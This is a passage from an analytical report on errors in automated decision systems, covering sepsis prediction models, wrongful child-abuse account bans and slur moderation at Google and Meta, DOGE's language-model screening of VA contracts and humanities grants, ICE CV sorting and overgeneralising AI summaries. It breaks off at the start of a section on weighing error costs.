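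Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of the model at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in New England, without showing the scores to staff. Across 198,494 encounters, the same scores had an AUC of 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 under the definition used in US hospital quality reporting, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. An AUC for sepsis is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

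They also repeated Kamran's check. The AUC for Sepsis-3 didn't change when they kept only the scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures, which was a large improvement on the first version. But it fell to 0.75 when they kept only those from before the first lactate order. Doctors often order lactate because they suspect sepsis, so the new version may still get some of its accuracy from doctors' suspicions.

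It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from local training. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version, without local training, had an AUC of 0.86 at three hospitals around Boston, well within the range of the locally trained copies. The better label and the new type of model may account for most of the improvement. None of these studies compared copies with and without local training on the same patients.

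In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Alert fatigue

Staff who see too many false alarms start to dismiss alerts without reading them, including correct ones. This is called alert fatigue. It is roughly the opposite of automation bias, but a hospital can have both problems if staff ignore alerts and are still reassured when no alert appears.

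The usual way of testing a sepsis model can hide the problem. Tuttle and colleagues point out that researchers often keep only one score from each hospital stay. They use the highest score in the hours before onset for a patient with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for a patient without it. In the Boston data, half of the stays without sepsis lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. This method also ignores any false alarms that a patient with sepsis set off days before onset.

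Tuttle and colleagues also tested the scores as staff would see them. For each hour of a stay, they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and precision fell from 14.5% to 4%, which means 24 false alerts for every correct one. When Wong and colleagues tested individual scores over a 12-hour window, the AUC fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.85, but they used a different calculation and locally trained models.

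Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one. This reduces interruptions, but patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off an alert too early, and the mute then blocks further alerts in the hours just before they become seriously ill. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53.

### A model that transferred

Duke University's Sepsis Watch suggests that a model can sometimes work in a new health system without retraining. It is a neural network that Duke trained on its own patients from 2014 and 2015 and has used since 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, at least as high as in Duke's original internal test.

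The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* shows how a model can have a high AUC and still miss most sepsis cases. The model's AUC was higher at Green, a standalone emergency department, than at the other three sites. But when the researchers set each site's threshold so that 20% of alerts would be correct, the model caught only 27% of sepsis cases at Green, compared with 76% at the main hospital in Akron. The threshold also determined how many alerts staff would have to handle. At a threshold of 0.1, Akron would have had 147 alerts a day, with about one in 47 correct. At 0.6, it would have had 29 a day, with about one in five correct.

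The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Duke's model is better than Epic's. The two models have not been tested on the same patients, and Sepsis Watch's task was easier because it covered only the first 36 hours after arrival at an emergency department. Epic's second version also does best in emergency departments, where patients range from slightly to critically ill and are easier to rank. Valan and colleagues, who include some of the model's developers, used old records, so no doctor in Ohio acted on the scores. Their definition of sepsis required a blood culture order, and the model kept producing scores until the patient met the whole definition, so some correct predictions may have come after a doctor already suspected sepsis.

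### Whether fairness survives the move

A model that treats groups equally in one hospital may not do so in another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that imaging models use signs of a patient's race, sex or age as shortcuts for predicting disease. Developers can correct for this and close the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the corrected models often weren't the fairest in new hospitals. The fairest models there tended to be those that encoded the least information about patients' race, sex or age. A hospital therefore can't rely on the developer's fairness test, just as it can't rely on the developer's AUC.

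The sepsis evidence is more reassuring about race. Wong and colleagues found no group for which the second version performed much better or worse than expected from the group's sepsis rate, and Sepsis Watch performed similarly for Black and White patients in Ohio. Age made a bigger difference in Boston. With the same threshold for everyone, the model caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. It also wrongly flagged about a third of the older patients who didn't have sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% of the younger ones.

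These checks have the same weakness as the bias tests in Amsterdam. As these researchers applied Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the patients they miss count as not having it, and a model that also misses them will seem to be right.

### Whether the alarm helps patients

A missed case harms a patient only if staff would have treated that patient better without the model, for instance because they took the lack of an alert as reassurance. The Michigan figures don't show how often that happened. An inaccurate alarm could still save lives if it made staff act sooner.

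Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved survival. In that study, the odds that a patient with sepsis would die in the hospital fell by 44% after the hospital introduced the alert. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that looks harder for sepsis will find more mild cases. Those patients usually survive, so the death rate can fall even if nobody receives better care.

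A children's model that an unnamed vendor supplied to two emergency departments provides somewhat better evidence. According to *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), the model was less accurate than the vendor had reported. Its alert prompted staff to gather and discuss the child. After the departments introduced it, children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, although the change in antibiotic timing was of borderline statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

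## Posts and accounts removed because their context was missed

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen penis to track an infection. A nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics, which cured the infection. Two days after he took the photos, Google closed his account for "harmful content", and within a week the police were investigating him.

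The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) calls the father Mark. He lost more than ten years of emails, contacts and family photos. He also lost his phone number, because Google supplied his phone plan, and without it he couldn't receive the security codes for his other accounts. The day after Mark's troubles began, the same thing happened to Cassio, a father in Houston whose son's paediatrician had asked for photos.

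### Known images and new ones

Technology companies look for child abuse images in two ways. The older method compares pictures with a database of known abuse images. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, released in 2009, turns each picture into a code called a hash, which still matches if somebody has altered the picture slightly. A match means a person has already judged the picture to be abuse. A photo a parent took this morning isn't in the database, so it will almost never match.

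Hash matching can't find abuse images that haven't already been identified. In 2018 Google introduced a classifier to find new ones. Google trained it on suspected abuse images from users' accounts, and on harmless pictures so that it wouldn't flag photos of babies in the bath. The classifier can lead police to children who nobody knew were being abused.

Google's classifier flagged Mark's photos when his phone automatically copied them to Google's servers. The photos were close-ups of a child's genitals, and one showed an adult's hand. Kashmir Hill, the reporter, saw them and thought the flag was understandable. An abuser could have taken a photo that looked the same. The nurse's request, the appointment and the prescription would have changed the judgement, but the photos showed none of these.

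A classifier's mistake can also spread to hash matching. American companies must report suspected abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, whose staff add new abuse images to the shared database. When Mark's wife learned this, she deleted the photos from her iPhone in case Apple flagged her too. There is no sign that the centre added the photos to the database, but it counted both men's sons among more than 4,260 potential new victims in 2021.

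### What the reviewers did with the explanation

Google says people check what the classifier flags before the company reports a user. Claire Lilley, its head of child safety operations, said paediatricians had advised the company on conditions that might appear in medical photos. She said the reviewers hadn't seen a rash or redness in Mark's photos. The reviewers were looking for the medical context in the photos themselves, where they were unlikely to find it.

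Mark explained the context when he appealed, but Google refused within days and gave no reason. The San Francisco police, who had obtained everything in his account, concluded that "no crime occurred". Mark sent Google the police report, and it refused again. Google also pointed to a video from six months earlier that showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could no longer view the video, but thought it was probably of his wife and son on an ordinary morning.

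An abuser would also give a medical reason, so Google couldn't believe every parent who gave one, but it could have asked for evidence. Cassio cleared himself with the Houston police by showing a detective his messages to the paediatrician. Police with access to Mark's whole account cleared him, and it's hard to see what further evidence he could have offered. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor, suspects that Google finds it easier to turn such people away than to decide which photos of children are appropriate.

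Neither father got his account back, according to an update from Hill relayed by Heer in *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*. A mother in Colorado got hers back after four months, once The New York Times had raised her case with Google.

Nobody outside Google can tell how often it wrongly closes accounts over child abuse material. Google closed more than 270,000 accounts for this reason in 2021, and The New York Times found two fathers whose accounts it had closed by mistake. Jon Callas of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought most people wrongly accused of this would keep quiet.

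### The Meta bans

In 2025, many more people said they had been wrongly accused of child exploitation, this time by Meta's Instagram and Facebook. By August, more than 500 users had contacted the BBC about bans they considered mistaken, and more than 36,000 people had signed a petition, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*.

One of them was a former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan. Instagram banned him in May, saying he had broken its rules on child sexual exploitation. He appealed, and the BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and confirmed the ban. At the end of July Instagram restored his account and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, Instagram banned him again and Facebook banned him for the first time.

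Meta admitted in June 2025 that it had banned some Facebook groups by mistake, but denied a wider problem. It wouldn't comment on individual cases, though it often restored accounts when the BBC asked about them. These reversals are good evidence that Meta banned some innocent people. They don't show how many, since some people who complain or sign a petition will have broken the rules. For comparison, Meta announced in July that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images involving children.

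It is also hard to tell how many of the mistakes came from missing context, because Meta didn't tell these users which post had supposedly broken the rules. A 21-year-old woman in Texas could only guess that the software had mistaken her and a friend, both in bikini tops, for children.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely more on AI to enforce its rules, though people would keep playing "a key role" in appeals against account bans. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that celebrates Juneteenth, the American holiday marking the end of slavery. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material without recognising that hackers had taken them over. She sent identity documents and complained to a regulator, but got the accounts back only after The New York Times intervened. Meta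 said its older tools, rather than the new AI, had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper asked about.

*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that by June large language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests. On 17 October Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of its national day of action. A Meta spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. If that was the cause, the software had missed the context, since a protest group posts most on the day of the protest. The next day Meta gave a different explanation, involving an automated tool that its security systems had detected.

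The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, will examine for the first time how the company disables accounts, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

### Why software mistakes a quotation for abuse

Software that moderates text has a similar problem, because the same words can be an insult, a joke or a complaint about an insult. A simple classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. Suppose a slur has a weight of 3, most other words have weights near zero, and the platform removes any post that scores above 2. A post that calls a stranger the slur scores about 3. So does a woman's post that says "a man on the bus called me a [slur] today". She is quoting the slur, and if she goes on to criticise the man, her post is also counter-speech, meaning speech that opposes abuse. The platform still removes both posts, because the words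 "called me" add almost nothing to the score.

A language model processes the words of a post together, so it can often identify a quotation. Satire is harder, because identifying it may require knowing that the author despises the view they are pretending to hold. Reclaimed slurs are harder still, because whether a slur is an insult or a sign of pride or friendship can depend on whether the author belongs to the group it targets.

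A model that sees only the text can't avoid these mistakes, however good it is. Suppose 70% of posts with a certain wording are abuse from outsiders and 30% are friendly posts from members of the group. The best estimate of the probability that a post with that wording is abuse is 0.7, and the model has to give that score to every such post, whoever wrote it. A platform that removes posts scoring above 0.5 will remove all the friendly ones along with the abuse, while one that sets the threshold at 0.8 will leave all the abuse up.

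Dialect also causes errors through the training labels. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The people who had labelled the collections often mistook ordinary phrases in the dialect for rudeness. Labellers called a tweet offensive less often when the researchers told them it was probably in African American English. The labels recorded what particular readers found offensive, which is only a proxy for whether a tweet is offensive.

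### Testing language models on reclaimed slurs

Newer moderation systems get their rules in plain language, much as a human moderator would. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether this helps, using four general language models and four systems built for moderation. The test used 300 posts from the dataset behind *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), 100 each for a slur against Black people, one against gay men and one against women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and in about 59% of the posts the majority considered the slur reclaimed.

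Chance and Chang measured agreement between each system and the community with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If a model agrees with the community on 55% of posts, and chance would produce 50%, κ is 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1. Perfect agreement gives 1. Across all three slurs, the systems' κ values ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and were highest for the slur against women. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system did worse than chance, and the best reached 0.04.

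Accuracy was also poor. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system beat that, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, but its developers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots. The results for Meta's LlamaGuard 3 are more revealing, because it often flagged reclaimed posts as hate even though its written policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people, which friendly use of a slur doesn't do.

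Adding instructions helped some systems and made others worse. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, the probability it assigned to a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that the instruction made the system more lenient, much as raising the threshold would, but no better at telling the two apart.

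The results may overstate how badly today's best systems would do, because GPT-4o and the other models tested are old. The comparison was also demanding, because the annotators answered as if the author belonged to the group, which the text of a post often doesn't reveal. A newer model may read the text better, but when the text doesn't show whether the author belongs to the group, the model will still need that information from another source.

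All three slurs are English. Software has usually had fewer examples to learn from in less widely used languages, so it probably misses more local jokes and insults in them. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and can adapt to regional slang, but its announcement gives no error rates by language. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees told the Guardian the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English.

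Automatic translation can make mistakes even in a major language such as Portuguese. During Brazil's October 2026 election, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned a comment calling his opponent a future "presidiário" (prisoner) into one calling him a future president.

### Appeals, reversals and error rates

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's moderation decisions. In two years, users appealed against 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

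It would be a mistake to conclude that 30% of all moderation decisions are wrong. People appeal more often when they think they are innocent, which pushes the reversal rate above the error rate. But reviewers can also reject good appeals, which pushes it down. Two invented platforms show how little the figure reveals:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
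| Wrong removals | 50,000 (5%) | 500,000 (50%) |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 47,500 | 50,000 |
| Reversals | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Reversal rate | 30% | 30% |

Suppose Platform A makes few mistakes and its reviewers correct every one that reaches them, while Platform B is wrong half the time and its reviewers reject 40% of the appeals they should accept. In statistics on appeal outcomes, Mark's rejected appeals would count as evidence that Google was right.

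To estimate its error rate, a platform has to recheck a random sample of its decisions, whether or not anyone appealed. Meta does something similar to estimate precision, the share of its actions that were correct, using samples of the content it acted on (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so almost one removal in ten was wrong (Meta, *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026).

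Meta also says that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures can be true, because the smaller one divides the mistakes by everything people post, including hundreds of billions of harmless posts such as holiday pictures and birthday wishes. Even so, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, Meta counted more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025. These figures cover content, so they can't show how many of the account bans were wrong.

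Users in the EU can also take disputes to independent bodies. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. It saw the content in only 2,907 of its roughly 10,300 decisions, and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In the rest, the platform didn't send the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. If defaults count as reversals, the rate rises to 88%.

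The centre had particular trouble reviewing account bans, because the platforms sent the relevant content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. It overturned 35% of the bans it could examine, but these may not be typical, since platforms may find it easier to supply evidence when their case is strong. The centre's decisions aren't binding. It also doesn't accept disputes about child abuse material or hacked accounts, so a European user in Mark's or Rodney's position would have to look elsewhere for help.

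### Missed abuse and human moderators

Platforms that remove less make fewer wrong removals, but they also leave up more abuse. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's platforms sent the American clearing house more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation. More than 660,000 of these concerned inappropriate contact with children, such as adults asking them for sexual images. No workforce could search hundreds of billions of posts for these cases without software. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies moderation, thought most people would accept some false positives to identify abused children, provided companies had a robust way of clearing the innocent.

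The European disputes suggest that platforms also leave up posts they should act on. Appeals Centre Europe examined 77 removals for hate speech and overturned 35, or 45%. It also examined 1,433 posts that platforms had left up after somebody reported them as hate speech, and found that the platform should have acted on 1,006, or 70%. Organised groups may have brought many of the clearest cases, so these percentages aren't error rates either. But they are a reason not to judge a moderation system by its wrongful removals alone. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argues that people in the region could suffer most from Meta's cuts to its safety teams, because online abuse there has sometimes led quickly to persecution offline.

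Human reviewers may not do better than software, despite what the complaints suggest. Meta says its new AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the systems found twice as many violations as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. However, the 13% reduction is modest, these are the company's own tests, and the systems could do much worse than their average on a particular language or kind of post.

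Human reviewers also made mistakes in several of the cases above. A Google reviewer confirmed the flag on Mark's photos, and a Meta moderator apparently confirmed Ryan's ban. Someone who sees only the flagged picture has no more context than the classifier. A human reviewer is most useful on appeal, when the user can supply the missing facts, provided the reviewer has time to check them and permission to act on them. Meta's staff cuts may make that harder. Employees described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half their staff, and said users now found it harder to reach anyone who could fix a mistake.

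Using people for all moderation would also cause serious harm. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a comment by the journalist Charles Arthur, who points out that human moderators continually have to look at the worst material and that it traumatises them.

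## Language models that judged government contracts, grants and CVs

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group then led by Elon Musk, used language models to pick out US government contracts and grants to cancel. This kind of task requires no new training. Someone writes instructions, called a prompt, and adds the text to judge. Such a system is quick to build, but its output rests on guesses about anything the prompt leaves out.

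### A contract tool built in a day

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and about 1,200 clinics for US military veterans. In February 2025 President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts, of which the VA had about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, started at DOGE on 17 March. The next day he built a tool, partly with AI-written code, to find contracts the VA could do without and label them "MUNCHABLE".

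The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and published an analysis of the prompts. The tool used an OpenAI model twice on each contract, first to extract details such as the supplier and the total value, then to classify the contract as "munchable" or not.

Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters. That is probably about 1,700 words, since English averages roughly six characters per word including spaces, though ProPublica puts it at about 2,500. In a 50-page contract with 3,000 characters per page, it is less than 7% of the text, and the opening pages usually contain only a sparse summary. Other OpenAI models could take more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA already had a contract for.

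### What the prompt left undefined

Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis, includes the wording of the prompt. It ranked contracts by their distance from the patient:

- Level 0 was direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse. The model was to spare these contracts.
- Level 1 was "necessary consultants" whose work VA staff couldn't take over. The model was to spare these too.
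- Level 2 and above was anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care". These contracts were munchable.

The prompt also classed services that VA employees could easily provide as munchable. It didn't explain what makes a consultant necessary or how to count layers. Yet nearly every justification the model wrote mentioned direct patient care in some form, and a third of the flags relied on the claim that staff could do the work. The tool flagged several contracts for internet connections on both grounds.

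A service can be far removed from direct patient care and still matter a great deal. Benjamin Ambrose worked under a contract to fix errors between VA computer systems that kept veterans from receiving benefits. After the VA cancelled the contract, he told lawmakers that nobody was left at the agency to do the work, ProPublica reports. It isn't known whether the tool had flagged that contract.

The prompt's instructions also contradicted each other. The model was supposed to spare the maintenance of critical medical equipment but flag "healthcare technology management", which is American hospitals' term for looking after medical equipment. The prompt also listed many kinds of audit and compliance review to spare, but the model flagged many contracts for such work as "soft services".

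A contract wouldn't show whether VA staff could take over a service. The tool flagged more than 500 contracts because they covered tasks listed in the prompt as easy to do in-house, such as call centres and basic computer support. But the VA had a hiring freeze and was planning to cut about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 workers. The prompt included nothing about the freeze, although Lavingia told ProPublica that he didn't want to cut contracts if the VA would then have to hire people.

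Lavingia revised the prompt after earlier runs, adding three "clarifications based on past analysis errors". All three are instructions to flag more contracts, so they addressed contracts the tool had missed but not those it had wrongly flagged. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that the tool wasn't aggressive enough.

### Invented values and missing facts

The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each. Some were worth as little as $35,000, so it overstated those almost a thousandfold. At that value, the contracts would have totalled about $37 billion. Anyone who sorted the results by value would have seen the same figure repeated.

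ProPublica traced some of the wrong values to outdated versions of contracts, and others to irrelevant numbers the model had taken from the page. The tool didn't need to extract values, because the government publishes them in its USASpending database. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the errors.

The model made a different mistake with a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients who can't move themselves. The contract described the lifts as critical safety devices. The model answered "not found" for every detail it was supposed to extract, which suggests it had almost no information. It still flagged the contract, on the grounds that there was no evidence of direct clinical support and that the services were presumably administrative.

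The prompt allowed the model to answer "not found" about a supplier or a price. For the decision itself, the model could choose "munchable", "not munchable" or "N/A", which was for contract modifications. It could not report that it needed more information, so a missing fact counted against the contract.

### What happened to the flagged contracts

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June 2025 the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, according to ProPublica, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research and one to analyse blood samples for a research project. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* explains that the reporters checked cancellations on public contracting websites and tried to talk to people who knew what the contracts did. Two dozen is therefore a minimum, but officials might have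 cancelled some of those contracts without the tool.

The "hundreds" in GIJN's title is harder to justify. The VA announced 585 cancellations on 3 March, two weeks before Lavingia started, according to a letter published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025). *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year Totaling $1.1 Billion* (Mordowanec, 2026) reports that the VA's inspector general later found that the department had terminated 435 contract actions, worth about $1.1 billion, out of the 2,210 it reviewed. That review covered the whole cost-cutting campaign, so its totals can't show how many contracts the VA cancelled because of the tool.

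Lavingia and the VA say that people reviewed the list before anyone cancelled a contract. Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He also argued that nobody could read all the contracts, which he estimated at 90,000, in 30 days.

A crude list can help reviewers decide what to read first, but only if the flagged contracts are more wasteful than a random selection and reviewers have enough time to disagree. They may not have had that time. On 21 February, in the weeks before the tool existed, officials received 1,049 contract actions to review, get approved and report back on in less than 11 hours, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026). An internal email limited the case for keeping a contract to one sentence of at most 255 characters.

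The inspector general found that these hurried reviews generally met the requirements for terminating contracts (Heckman, 2026, *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*). But an official can meet those requirements without knowing whether a hospital needs the contract. Officials say the cancellations did no harm, but the Senate committee's minority staff reviewed more than 650 terminated contracts and concluded that most appeared to be for services to veterans or critical VA operations.

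### Grants sorted by an undefined label

DOGE also used ChatGPT on grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and other cultural organisations. In April 2025 the NEH terminated more than 1,400 grants. ACLS, an association of scholarly societies that sued over the decision, calls it the largest mass termination in the agency's history. DOGE officials had ordered a search of grants from the Biden years for links to subjects like "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). According to SDNY Blog, the court found that this departed sharply from the NEH's usual review process.

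DOGE asked ChatGPT to answer yes or no whether each grant was related to DEI, but didn't give it DOGE's definition of the term. A judge based this finding on the depositions of two DOGE members, according to *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*, a Washington Post article reprinted by Reader Supported News.

Suppose a museum applies for a grant to catalogue letters from a nineteenth-century mill town, and some of the writers were Black or Irish. The project counts as DEI if the term includes any research that touches on a minority, but not if it means programmes to recruit or promote people from minorities. A model can't get this right by reading the application more carefully, because the answer depends on what DOGE meant by DEI.

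Requiring a yes or no also hides how uncertain each answer is. Suppose a model gives 200 grants a 99% chance of being related to DEI and another 300 a 55% chance, and these estimates are accurate. About 2 of the 200 and 135 of the 300 would be unrelated. A yes-or-no prompt puts all 500 on the same list, so a reviewer can't tell that almost all the mistakes are among the 300.

The scholarly societies won their case. On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants and that cancelling them violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. She permanently blocked the government from enforcing the terminations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). The Free Speech Center notes that she also thought many of the cancelled grants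 had nothing to do with DEI.

The government had argued that if the grants were sorted by viewpoint, ChatGPT did the sorting. McMahon rejected this, and PBS quotes her calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project". More accurate labels wouldn't have made the terminations lawful, because the government would still have cancelled grants for the views they expressed, and DOGE would still have lacked the authority to cancel them.

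### The word "officer"

In autumn 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was hiring thousands of people and used an AI tool to sort their CVs. Recruits who had worked as law enforcement officers took four weeks of training online. Everyone else was supposed to take an eight-week course in person at an academy in Georgia.

Two unnamed officials told NBC News that the tool had put people on the short course because their CVs contained the word "officer". The Independent reports that this included people who had only written that they hoped to become ICE officers. Futurism adds that a shopping mall security officer would also have qualified. The tool flagged most new applicants as experienced officers, which should have looked suspicious to anyone who knew the recruits' backgrounds.

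Nobody has published the number of untrained recruits who went on to field offices, and ICE was reportedly calling people back for more training. The two officials are the story's only sources, and they called the software an AI tool but apparently didn't say what kind. It seems to have worked more like a keyword search than a language model.

The recruits lost some training, but the people they might go on to arrest faced the greater risk. There's no evidence that the error contributed to the best-known ICE shooting of that winter, in which Jonathan Ross killed Renee Nicole Good in Minneapolis. According to the news report in the AI Incident Database, Ross had more than ten years' experience at the agency and wouldn't have gone through the screening.

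### What a stronger model would fix

Of the errors in this section, the recruiting error would be the easiest to fix with a stronger model. Today's language models can distinguish a police officer from someone who hopes to become one. ICE would still have to decide whether a prison officer or a military police officer counts as experienced, and state its decision in the prompt.

Longer inputs would also solve the truncation problem, and models that could take them already existed when Lavingia wrote his tool. A model given the whole ceiling-lift contract would probably have spared it. But the full text of a call-centre contract wouldn't show that the VA couldn't hire anyone to answer the phones.

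A model that was allowed to search other sources could look up some of these facts, such as a contract's value in USASpending. It would also need the option to answer "I can't tell". Staff would then have to handle those cases, which takes time the tool was meant to save.

Undefined criteria are harder for a better model to overcome. It might choose a more sensible meaning of "DEI" or "necessary consultant", but the choice would still be the model's, and officials might not notice it. Definitions in the prompt helped GPT-4o in Chance and Chang's tests on reclaimed slurs. That model is old, and a current one may infer an unstated meaning correctly more often, but it can't do so reliably if officials disagree about what the term means.

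A model cannot make up for a missing check before action. The VA made an even larger valuation error without Lavingia's tool. In May 2025 it told Congress that one contract action was worth more than $21 billion, when the true figure was about $74 million. Bureaucracy Times attributes the inflated figures to a dashboard that miscalculated contract values and to officials who didn't know contracting terms. *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the VA first claimed $120.9 billion in terminated contracts, while the inspector general found $1.1 billion.

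A better model could make human review less effective. More than a thousand identical values are easy to spot, but if a model is right 98% of the time and gives fluent reasons for its wrong answers, reviewers have less reason to look closely, and automation bias makes them more likely to accept its mistakes. A simple precaution would be to run the tool on a few hundred contracts that experienced staff had already judged, and count how many essential ones it flagged. This would have taken Lavingia's team perhaps a few days of a 30-day review.

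### Summaries that are broader than the evidence

Lavingia's prompt also asked for a one- or two-sentence description of each contract. Officials increasingly read summaries like these instead of the documents, and a summary can mislead them even if the model makes no decision.

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the original texts to check whether the summaries drew broader conclusions than the scientists had. For example, a paper might report that a drug lowered blood pressure in a trial of 240 adults. Summarising this as "The drug lowers blood pressure" leaves out who took it and presents a past result as a general truth. "Doctors should prescribe the drug" adds a recommendation that the trial may not support.

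Most of the models overgeneralised, even when prompted for accuracy. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so at rates of 26% to 73%. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that the odds of overgeneralising were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

They describe this as nearly five times more likely, but 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10% of human summaries overgeneralise, the odds are 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 0.54 for the models, which is a probability of 0.54 ÷ 1.54, or 35%. The models would then overgeneralise three and a half times as often as people, which is still a large difference.

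Newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, so overgeneralisation doesn't necessarily disappear as models improve. All ten models are now out of date, though, and the trend may not have lasted. A broad conclusion can also be true, since the drug may well work for people outside the trial. But a hospital committee that reads only "the drug lowers blood pressure" can't tell that nobody over 50 took part.

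## How the severity of these failures is assessed

Whoever sets a threshold judges how bad each kind of error is, even if they never write the judgement down. When the hypothetical bank froze accounts that scored above 0.8, it accepted missing some thefts in order to freeze fewer honest customers' accounts. The simplest way to assess severity is to put numbers on that trade-off.

### Probability times cost

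The method multiplies the harm from each possible error by the probability of that error. Let p be the probability that a case has the property the system is meant to detect, C_FP the harm from a false positive, and C_FN the harm from a false negative. The method treats correct decisions as harmless.

- Flagging the case is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
- Leaving the case alone is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN.

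The system should flag the case only if (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN. Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by C_FP + C_FN gives

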